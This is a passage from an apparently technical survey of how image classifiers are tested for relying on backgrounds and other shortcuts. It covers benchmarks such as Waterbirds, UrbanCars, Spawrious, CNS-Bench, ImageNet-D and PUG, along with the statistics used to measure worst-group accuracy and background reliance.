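They also report that networks need the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every picture that the network got right in Original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, without using Mixed-Same as a control. That network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the drop in accuracy occurred even when the new backgrounds came from the same class.

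The paper also reports that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified with the right choice of background. This figure is based on the worst background found for each object, so it shows that networks are vulnerable to a deliberate search but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene would fool them. Some backgrounds were far more misleading than others. The most effective insect background made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

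Pasting also lets researchers compare pictures one at a time, as Wang and Lu did in their study of network layers. They discarded pairs with obvious editing artefacts, which made the comparison cleaner but limited the results to pictures that were easy to edit.

### UrbanCars: two cues at once

Waterbirds has one built-in shortcut, but a street photograph may contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each picture has a car in the centre, a second object to its right and a scene behind them. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van.

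Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest and field roads. The second object might be a fire hydrant or stop sign for the city, or a cow or horse for the country. In training, the scene and the second object each independently match the car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of pictures (0.95 × 0.95), only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all eight combinations of car type, scene and second object equally often.

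Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the average for the training proportions when the scene, the object or both were unusual. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever labelled group has the highest loss. Group DRO needs to know which group each picture belongs to, so they could tell it about the scene, the object or both:

| Training | Average accuracy | Loss with unusual scene | Loss with unusual object | Loss with both unusual |
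|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, scene labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With scene labels only, the loss from unusual scenes fell by more than two-thirds, but the loss from unusual objects more than doubled. The reverse happened with object labels only. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In the scene-label case, a test that varied only the scene would have shown the improvement but missed the increased loss from unusual objects.

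Methods that try to find the unusual pictures without labels had a related problem. During ordinary training, the network learned the scene first. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the scene in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to pictures that an early version of the network gets wrong. When that early version had made one pass, the method reduced the loss from unusual scenes but increased the loss from unusual objects. With two passes, the effects were reversed.

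Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines their outputs. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model that combines cues to predict a label. In one version, a cue that agrees with the label with probability p in training has a strength of log(p / (1 − p)). The model adds the strengths of the car and any cues that point to the correct label, subtracts those of any misleading cues, and is right if the total is positive. If a cue appears at random in training, it no longer predicts the label and its strength drops to zero.

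Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2, and the scene and the object each agree 95% of the time, which gives them 2.9. The totals for pictures in which the car's shape points the right way are then:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Scene randomised in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and object usual | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only scene unusual | 2.2 | 5.1 |
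| Only object unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Scene and object unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 |

After ordinary training, the model can classify a picture correctly when only the scene or only the object is misleading, because the other cue offsets it and the car tips the balance. When both are misleading, together they outweigh the car. This would explain why, in UrbanCars, accuracy drops by 69.2 points when both are unusual, far more than the sum of the two separate drops (26.5 points). Randomising the scene during training means it no longer offsets a misleading object, so the model gets those pictures wrong.

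The object's own strength is still 2.9 in this example, so a bigger loss from unusual objects doesn't prove that a network now relies more on objects. The network may only have lost something that used to offset their effect.

Alavi also proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as training randomises more cues. The UrbanCars results fit this: the drop in accuracy when both cues were unusual shrank even when group DRO had labels for only one cue. But a partial fix could still reduce accuracy in a setting where only the remaining cue varies.

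To test the explanation on photographs, Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds that matched the label in 90% of training pictures. Randomising the background reduced accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark reduced accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. These drops were much smaller than in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

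### A watermark shortcut in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many ImageNet training pictures labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of these validation pictures correctly, compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

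ImageNet-W tests for reliance on the watermark by laying a similar transparent one over every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% on these pictures, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. On average across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7.

The rise for cartons is more convincing evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy, because covering part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise. A mark across the middle of a picture could reduce accuracy simply by hiding part of the object. For ResNet-50, the average probability assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so mistaking things for cartons probably explains only part of the 26.7-point fall.

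The shortcut also affected CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and captions from the web. Their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" also reports that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another on ImageNet, though the evidence there is weaker. Training with altered textures or altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

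### Designs with more factors

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) gives up realism for much finer control. It places a handwritten digit on a grey background and sets the digit's shape, texture, hue, lightness, position and size independently, which allows 54,000 combinations. In each experiment, a network learns to predict one factor from training images in which another factor is linked to it. Background scenery is not one of the six factors, but the experiments can show which kinds of exceptions to the link help a network avoid a shortcut.

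A few exceptions to the correlation in the training set often helped a great deal. When hue always matched the digit in DiagViB-6 training pictures, a small ResNet got 0% of digits right in test pictures where hue and digit didn't match. It got 98% right when 5% of training pictures broke the link. Waterbirds has the same share of exceptions but much worse results on its rare groups. Two likely reasons are that DiagViB-6 has about 2,200 exceptions, compared with 240 in Waterbirds, and that digits are easier to recognise than birds. Correlation strength alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a dataset is.

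Varying the colour of one class did little to help networks recognise the others in new colours. In one experiment, two digits appeared in both red and green while a third was always blue. The networks were hardly better at recognising the third digit in a new colour than if every digit had appeared in only one colour. If the same is true of photographs, showing cows on many backgrounds would not stop a network from relying on sand to recognise camels.

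As the number of cues grows, some combinations become very rare in the training data. In another of Alavi's experiments, 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs carried four artificial cues, each matching the label 95% of the time. On average, fewer than one of those pictures would have all four cues mismatched with its label. The network scored 99.2% on familiar data and 0% on its worst group. Alavi then used eight cues and randomised four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

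## Building test images with generators and renderers

Image generators and 3D renderers avoid the flaws of cutting and pasting because they produce the object and its surroundings together. A generator is a trained network that turns a description into a picture, and a renderer calculates a picture from 3D models, lights and a camera position. Both can produce thousands of pictures of rare combinations, such as bulldogs in a jungle, but a generated picture labelled "bulldog" may not show a bulldog.

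### Dogs generated from prompts

*Spawrious* consists entirely of generated pictures. They cover four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) and six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Its makers chose dog breeds because they look fairly alike, which makes the task harder. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image generator, and filled in the same template for each picture:

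one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]

A prompt might begin "one brown corgi running on a beach, foggy day" and end with a fixed list of style terms such as "hyperrealistic" and "close up". The options for fur, pose and time of day gave 72 versions of each pairing of breed and background. The researchers chose among these versions at random, so fur, pose and time of day should not predict the breed.

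The generator sometimes produced pictures without the dog specified in the prompt. The researchers used a captioning model to write a short description of every picture, and kept only those whose descriptions contained key words such as "dog". They do not report how many pictures this removed. The filter probably missed many pictures of the wrong breed, because "a dog in the snow" describes a labrador as well as a corgi. The finished dataset has 152,064 pictures, with 3,168 for each of the 24 pairings under each of two kinds of correlation.

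### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In a one-to-one (O2O) correlation, each breed has its own usual background. These are the proportions for bulldogs in O2O-Hard, the hardest test of this kind:

| Breed | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | 100% mountain |

A training environment is a portion of the training data with its own proportions. The link between bulldogs and jungle is weaker in the second environment, and some training methods can use that difference as a sign that the link is unreliable. Ordinary training pools the two environments.

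Dachshunds usually appear on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert, and the exceptions for all four breeds show a beach. In the test pictures, each breed appears against another breed's usual background. Bulldogs are on mountains, for example, and dachshunds are in snow, so a network that used only the background would get every test picture wrong.

This is stricter than Waterbirds, where a few training waterbirds are on land. In O2O-Hard, all the exceptions are on the beach, so bulldogs appear on mountains only in the test pictures. The medium version is less consistent because its test corgis stand on snow, which appears in none of its training pictures. Errors on them may therefore come from an unfamiliar background rather than a misleading one.

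In a many-to-many (M2M) correlation, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the M2M-Hard training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches or snow, and labradors and corgis appear only on mountains or in deserts. The background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a network also has to look at the dog. It might learn that snow means a bulldog or a dachshund, then use leg length to decide between them. That rule would work on every training image but fail on every test image, because the test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

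### How networks scored on Spawrious

In the 2023 experiments, networks scored 98–99% on new pictures with the training proportions. Their accuracy after ordinary training was much lower on the shifted tests, where guessing would score 25%:

| Network | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
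| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

The ResNet-50 averaged about 70%, and the best of five methods meant to reduce reliance on such correlations raised this to 77.5%. A vision transformer (ViT-B/16) averaged only 59% with ordinary training.

The errors suggest that the background caused them. In O2O-Hard, the most common mistake was calling a dachshund a labrador, and the test dachshunds were on snow, the labradors' usual background. The paper also describes a network trained on M2M-Hard that called a bulldog on snow a labrador, but this example conflicts with the paper's table, which puts bulldogs on snow in the training set.

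The many-to-many scores also show that the networks had learned something about the dogs. Each background goes with two breeds, so a network that used only the background could score no more than 50% on familiar pictures. The networks scored 98–99%, which required telling a bulldog from a dachshund. Their failures on the shifted test therefore mean that they also gave a lot of weight to the background, not that they ignored the dogs.

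The names "easy", "medium" and "hard" are based on test results, not theory. The researchers tried different arrangements of breeds and backgrounds, including 20 random ones for each kind of correlation, and named them according to how badly ordinary training did. The names match the ResNet-18's scores, but the ResNet-50 did worse on M2M-Medium than on M2M-Hard. Because the researchers chose arrangements by their scores, a developer can't use the averages to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose from a typical change of background.

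In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report considerably higher accuracy for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, 91.0% on O2O-Easy and 77.4% on M2M-Hard. Some of the improvement may come from different starting weights and tuning. Medina and colleagues also chose which version of the network to keep partly by its worst-group accuracy, whereas the 2023 experiments used accuracy on held-out training data. M2M-Hard is still difficult, as ordinary training reached only 54.9% on the worst group and their own method reached 66.3%.

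### Shifts with graded severity

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses generated series of images in which the weather or artistic style changes gradually. The series cover 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog, cartoon style and pencil sketch. They make it possible to measure how much change a network tolerates before it fails, which a test that only compares grass with sand cannot do.

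Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. For each class and each kind of change, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of adjustments to the generator's weights. The adapter for foxes in snow shifts the result of the prompt "a picture of a fox" towards that of "a fox in heavy snow". It works as a slider, because the researchers can multiply the adjustments by any strength s:

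weights used = original weights + s × adjustments

They generated each picture at six strengths, from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5. All six versions start from the same noise, and the slider stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the general layout forms. As the snow gets deeper, the fox therefore keeps roughly the same shape and position.

For each series, the failure point is the lowest strength at which a classifier gets the picture wrong. If it recognises the fox at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. Failures accumulated gradually as the snow increased, while most failures in cartoon style occurred at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to label the cartoons "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of the answers counted as failures are arguably correct.

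The ranking of models also changed with severity. A standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures when the painting style was mild but worse when it was strong, so testing at only one strength could have ranked it above or below them.

The strengths are not physical units, so strength 2 doesn't mean twice as much snow as strength 1. Raising the strength by 0.5 brought the picture closer to the description of the intended change in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.5. CNS-Bench also applies the same changes to every class, so it doesn't reverse a link between class and background. A drop in accuracy on its snow pictures shows that snow makes recognition harder, but it doesn't show that the network had learned to use the scenery as a shortcut.

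Friedman and Chowers control severity without choosing a particular thing to change. Their generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. They generate the training pictures from one region of codes and the test pictures from another, and define the intensity of the shift as

intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap ÷ size of the test region)

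Suppose the training region is half a sphere and the test region is the same half rotated by 45 degrees. Three quarters of the test region overlaps the training region, so the intensity is 0.25.

Networks lost accuracy on the shifted pictures even when people could see little difference. The loss grew roughly in proportion to the average distance between a test picture and the most similar training picture. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region barely changed the loss, but training on pictures from the whole space of codes removed it. If the same holds for backgrounds, another thousand photographs of cows on grass would barely help a network recognise cows on sand.

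This method can't identify what a network relies on, because a new latent code may change the background, pose, colour and shape at once. The generator can also produce obvious artefacts, which led Friedman and Chowers to mostly leave out the pictures made at the strongest setting of one of their ImageNet shifts.

### When the change destroys the object

A generator asked for heavy snow may bury a fox completely or turn it into something else. If that picture stays in the test, the generator's mistake may be counted as the classifier's. Dünkel and colleagues measured how often generators made such mistakes. They started with 2,966 pictures that had passed checks for the right class, then used the slider to add snow or cartoon style. Automatic checks accepted the easy cases, and graduate students judged the rest.

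| Slider strength | Pictures that still showed the class |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 1.0 | 98.0% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% |
| 2.0 | 84.2% |
| 2.5 | 71.1% |

At the highest strength, a classifier that recognised every remaining object would still appear to have lost 29 points.

To remove the bad pictures automatically, the researchers built a filter from two existing models, CLIP and DINOv2, without training either on ImageNet labels. Two of the filter's four checks use CLIP to compare the picture with a written description of the class. The other two compare the picture with its unaltered version, one using CLIP and the other using DINOv2. The filter rejects a picture that fails at least two checks. On the hand-labelled pictures, it caught 88% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones.

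A simpler filter that used only CLIP and the class description caught 90% of the bad pictures but wrongly rejected 36% of the good ones. Those good pictures tended to be hard to classify, so removing them made a classifier look more robust than it was. A filter that is too weak makes the classifier look less robust, because the generator's mistakes then count as the classifier's.

The final filter reduced 420,000 pictures to 192,168, or 46%. The researchers dropped a whole series if any of its six pictures failed, so fewer than half of the pictures may have failed. Keeping only complete series allows a fair comparison between strengths, but it probably favours objects that remain easy to recognise under heavy snow. People checked 300 of the remaining pictures and found three that did not show the right class.

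The choice of filter may also favour some of the models tested. Averaged over all 14 changes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% without the slider to 72% at full strength, while one version of CLIP fell only from 87% to 82%. CLIP may well be more robust, but the filter was partly based on CLIP, so pictures that CLIP could not match to their class were more likely to be missing from the test.

### Biases in the generator

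Even when the generator gets the object and background right, it fills in whatever the prompt leaves open according to patterns in its training images. If most photographs of dogs on beaches show them running, the generated dogs may run more often on beaches than in snow. Posture would then change along with the background, as it does for the swimming dogs in NICO++. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a failure in their test can't always be attributed to the intended change.

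The generated objects can also differ from the photographs a classifier was trained on. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of objects generated from plain class names, before any change of weather or style. To narrow this gap, Dünkel and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to adjust how the generator represents each class name, and the ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 74%.

A useful control for background tests would be to train a second network on equal numbers of images of every object-background pairing. If that network also did badly on bulldogs on mountains, the cause might be poorly generated bulldogs. The 98–99% scores on Spawrious do not rule this out, because they cover only the pairings in each training set.

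### Selecting pictures because models fail on them

Most generated pictures are easy for current models, so a dataset's maker may be tempted to keep only the hard ones. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this deliberately in *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of object, combining each kind with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, one at a time. A version of CLIP recognised 96% of the objects in the pictures with varied backgrounds, although it scored only 75% on ImageNet photographs.

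The researchers then kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people checked these pictures, 4,835 remained, including 3,764 made to test backgrounds. One of them shows a bench in a swimming pool, and CLIP labels it "swimming trunks". A ResNet-101 that was not used in the selection scored 12.6% on the final set, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet.

This drop says little about how often backgrounds mislead networks, because the selection alone could produce it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and these turned out to be even harder:

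| Model | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65.2% | 72.0% |

They take this as evidence that generated pictures which cause errors in some models also cause errors in others, much as difficult photographs do. The comparison supports that conclusion and makes ImageNet-D a useful collection of failures to study.

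The scores of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, should also be compared with a different baseline. The researchers gave them only two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP had rated most likely. Guessing would therefore score 50%, so MiniGPT-4's 72% is less impressive than it looks beside CLIP's 22%.

Keeping only the pictures that models get wrong also collects the generator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 generated pictures don't show the right object, and the models fail on all of them. Suppose they also fail on 2% of the 99,000 good pictures, which is 1,980. About a third of the selected pictures would then be bad, compared with 1% of the original set. A test built this way therefore needs a much stricter check for bad pictures than one that keeps every picture.

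Graduate students first checked the ImageNet-D pictures, and paid online workers then assessed the quality of the result. Ten workers looked at each picture shown to them and answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the item pictured could be used as that object. Each task of up to 20 pictures included one with an obvious "yes", one with an obvious "no" and two that appeared twice. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got the obvious ones wrong or contradicted themselves. The remaining 679 workers reached 91% agreement on a sample of the pictures. The paper does not say how many pictures were rejected at either stage.

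This check is easier than the classifier's task because the workers already knew the name of the object. Someone who agrees that an odd shape could be a ladle might not have called it a ladle unprompted. The 91% therefore supports the labels, but it does not show that people would score 91% on the same test.

Models may also score low because they are unfamiliar with generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues further trained a ResNet-18 on data that included about 111,000 generated pictures, all of which the selecting models had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, but its accuracy on the real photographs of ObjectNet rose only from 21.5% to 26.1%. The much larger gain on generated pictures suggests that the network had partly adapted to the generator's style.

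### Rendering scenes in a game engine

With a renderer, the researcher places the object directly in the scene instead of describing it in a prompt that a generator might only partly follow. *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, uses Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. The researcher writes a short file that specifies the object, its size and texture, the scene, the light and the camera angle, and the engine produces a picture in about a second.

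One of its datasets, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations, 215,040 pictures in total. The elephant, for example, is the same 3D model in every scene. If a network recognises it on a road but not in a museum, with everything else equal, the change of background must have caused the failure.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It scored over 99% on its training pictures and 80% on pictures with the new backgrounds. The test used the same 3D animals as the training, so the network did not always ignore an unfamiliar background, even when it had seen the object thousands of times. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy was much lower.

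Showing some of the animals on every background lowered accuracy on the remaining combinations, probably because it created a new correlation. If only ten animals appear in the museum during training, the museum becomes evidence for those ten, and the network is more likely to misclassify the others there. The effect depends on the feature, since showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy.

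A second dataset, PUG: ImageNet, is used to test existing classifiers without retraining them. Its 88,328 pictures show objects from 151 ImageNet classes, with one factor changed at a time. A ResNet-50 that scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs scored 29.5% when the background varied. It also scored only 35.7% when the object's size varied and 38.1% when the camera moved around the object, so much of the drop may come from the rendered objects themselves. To isolate the effect of the background, a researcher would have to compare each object's results in different scenes with its results in one standard scene.

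Renderers are also limited by the supply of 3D models. PUG: ImageNet uses 724 models, fewer than five per class, so one badly made chair model can noticeably affect the score for chairs. In PUG: Animals, a network can learn the exact shape of a single elephant without learning what elephants have in common. Dünkel and colleagues also note that snow and other weather are very hard to model in a traditional renderer, which is one reason they used a generator.

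Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, matched 3D models from the large ShapeNet library to ImageNet classes and rendered them in Unreal Engine 5, varying the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. Accuracy was much lower on the rendered images than on photographs. The drop was drastic for a ResNet-50 and smaller for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, though both also had trouble with views from above. Further training with ImageNet labels made models respond more strongly to structures in the background.

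Leinberger also scored the answers by ShapeNet's broader categories, and the models did better than when scored on exact ImageNet classes. Some of the errors were therefore confusions between similar classes, and a test of background reliance should not count these as evidence that the network missed the object.

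## Turning test scores into a measure of background reliance

A network can do badly on a controlled shift test because it relies on the background, because the objects are hard to recognise, or both. Researchers use several measures to separate these causes, and the measures can give conflicting results for the same network.

### One table, five measures

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cows, camels and goats. In training, the three animals were equally common, and 90% of cows stood on grass, 90% of camels on sand and 90% of goats on rock. The rest of each class was divided evenly between the other two backgrounds. For the test, a researcher cuts out 100 of each animal and pastes every one onto all three backgrounds, which gives nine groups of 100 pictures. These are invented results:

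| Animal and background | Labelled cow | Labelled camel | Labelled goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (usual) | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow on sand | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Cow on rock | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Camel on sand (usual) | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | 24 | 74 | 2 |
| Camel on rock | 3 | 87 | 10 |
| Goat on rock (usual) | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| Goat on grass | 37 | 3 | 60 |
| Goat on sand | 28 | 8 | 64 |

Write A(y, b) for the accuracy on animal y against background b. The main measures are then:

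| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Sum of A(y, b) × each group's share of the training set | 86.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest A(y, b) | 60% |
| Background gap | Accuracy on usual backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds | 88.0% − 79.7% = 8.3 points |
| Accuracy on a reversed test | Mean of A(cow, sand), A(camel, rock) and A(goat, grass) | 75.7% |
| Paired change, camels moved from sand to grass | Mean over camels of s(grass) − s(sand) | −24 points |

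In the last row, s is the network's score on one picture, which here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score can also be the probability the network assigns to the right label, which reflects changes too small to alter the answer.

The network's accuracy on camels falls 24 points on grass, to 74%. Its accuracy on goats falls only 10 points when they are moved from rock to grass, but goats on grass still have the lowest score because the network is less accurate on goats on every background. A developer who went by worst-group accuracy would therefore start with goats on grass, because that measure doesn't show the larger drop for camels.

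### What each measure can show

Average accuracy is a very poor measure of reliance on backgrounds. Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 scored 95.6% and 96.2% on unaltered pictures, but their background gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that stopping ordinary training after one pass through the data lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%.

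Worst-group accuracy is more informative, but a low value has more than one possible cause. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) states that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes, but this holds only if the model can recognise the objects. If the invented network ignored backgrounds and kept its 70% accuracy on goats, its worst-group accuracy would still be only 70%.

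The background gap avoids this problem because the objects are equally hard on both sides of the comparison. However, it is an average, so it does not show that camels on grass are affected most. It also depends on the number of classes, because a random background is sometimes the object's usual one. With k equally likely background types, the gap is (1 − 1/k) times the full drop from usual to unusual backgrounds. In the example, the gap is two-thirds of 12.5 points. With two types it would be half the drop, and with the nine in ImageNet-9 it would be eight-ninths, so gaps from different datasets are not directly comparable.

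A reversed test gives the clearest result when accuracy falls below chance, which is 33% here. The invented network's 75.7% shows that it mostly uses the animal, but not how much the background contributes, because the goats would lower the score even if the background had no effect.

None of these measures counts false alarms. The network labels 385 of the 900 pictures "cow", but only 264 of those 385 show cows, so its precision for cows is 69%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have *lower* precision on their worst class. Someone using a classifier to decide which patients need treatment would want to know both its worst-group accuracy and its precision.

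### Separating reliance from difficulty

If the background is misleading the network, its errors should go to the class that usually has that background. Simply counting such errors is not enough, though. Of the 40 goats on grass that the network gets wrong, it labels 37 "cow", which looks like strong evidence that the grass is to blame. But it also labels 28 of the same goats "cow" on rock, so they probably look like cows to it anyway. The useful quantity is the increase:

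pull of background b = share labelled as b's usual class on b − share labelled as that class on the object's own usual background

For goats moved to grass, the pull is 37 − 28 = 9 points. For camels moved to grass, it is 24 − 1 = 23 points. Averaged over all six unusual pairings, the pull is 11.7 points and the total accuracy loss is 12.5 points. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from mistaking the animal for the one usually seen on that background. If the new backgrounds had only made the animals harder to see, more of the extra errors should have gone to the third class.

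This check needs at least three classes. Waterbirds has only two, so a network that misclassifies a waterbird on land must label it a landbird, whatever the reason for the mistake. Comparing accuracy across groups can still help identify the reason. For ordinary training, *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that accuracy on waterbirds falls from 96.3% on water to 72.6% on land, while accuracy on landbirds rises from 73.3% on water to 99.3% on land. If land scenes made birds harder to see, accuracy on landbirds should have been lower there too.

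### Why matched pairs are stronger evidence

Each bird in the Waterbirds test set appears only once, so the waterbirds on land are not the same birds as those on water, and one group might contain more small or half-hidden birds. With random assignment and hundreds of birds, this difference should be slight, but it could be large in photographs collected from different places. A matched pair removes the difference by showing the same object on two backgrounds. The object should be pasted in both images, because comparing an original photograph with a pasted one would again introduce the problem of paste artefacts.

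Pairs also reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. Suppose that when the 100 goats move from rock to sand, 14 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Two separate sets would show only the 6-point drop in accuracy, from 70% to 64%, but the pairs show that the background changed at least 22 answers.

The sampling error is usually smaller too. If b answers become wrong and c become right among n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the change is about

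1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the goats, this margin of error is ±9.1 points. It would be ±13.0 points with two separate sets of 100 goats. Both margins are larger than 6 points, so even a paired test needs more than 100 objects to detect a 6-point drop.

Some of a model's answers would change even if the researcher replaced one patch of rock with another. In a careful paired test, the researcher therefore also swaps backgrounds of the same type, and attributes to background type only the additional changes that occur when backgrounds of different types are swapped.

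### Sampling error in a single group

For a group of n pictures with accuracy A, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). At 90% accuracy, the margin is ±2.3 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set and ±5.1 points for the 133 in the validation set. A developer who picks between models scoring 88% and 91% on that validation group is therefore choosing largely by chance.

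The margin of error covers only the choice of test pictures. Retraining the same network from a different random start can change the score by more. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran group DRO five times on Waterbirds with the same settings. The average worst-group accuracy was 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with about 1.3 points expected from sampling error alone.

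Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the lowest of several scores that each vary by chance. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups, and each group has 133 test pictures. Its worst-group accuracy would average about 87.3%. With nine such groups, it would average about 86.1%.

The bias is small when one group is much worse than the others, because that group nearly always comes last, but it matters more when the groups have similar accuracies. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the group accuracies of ordinarily trained networks had a standard deviation of 12.65 points on Waterbirds, but only 0.65 on a benchmark made from ImageNet-9. Noise may largely determine which group scores worst on the ImageNet-9 benchmark.

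One way to avoid the bias is to choose the group before seeing any results. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports minority-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the fewest training pictures. That group usually also has the lowest accuracy, but it doesn't have to.

### Choosing a model with group labels

Developers usually try many settings, save versions of the network at different points in training, and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If they choose by worst-group accuracy, someone must first label the background of every validation picture. Those labels identify the feature that is going to shift, so choosing a model this way uses that knowledge even if the training did not.

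*Just Train Twice* measured how much this helps three methods that need no group labels for training. These are their worst-group accuracies on the Waterbirds test set:

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |

Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern for seven methods on two image and two text datasets. Without group labels in the validation set, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used worst-group accuracy to choose the best version of every method it compared, including methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it gives all of them information that a developer might not have.

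Few labels are needed. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 pictures), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, which would contain only about seven waterbirds on land. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately kept the validation data as skewed as the training data and found that the shortage of minority pictures made model selection unreliable.

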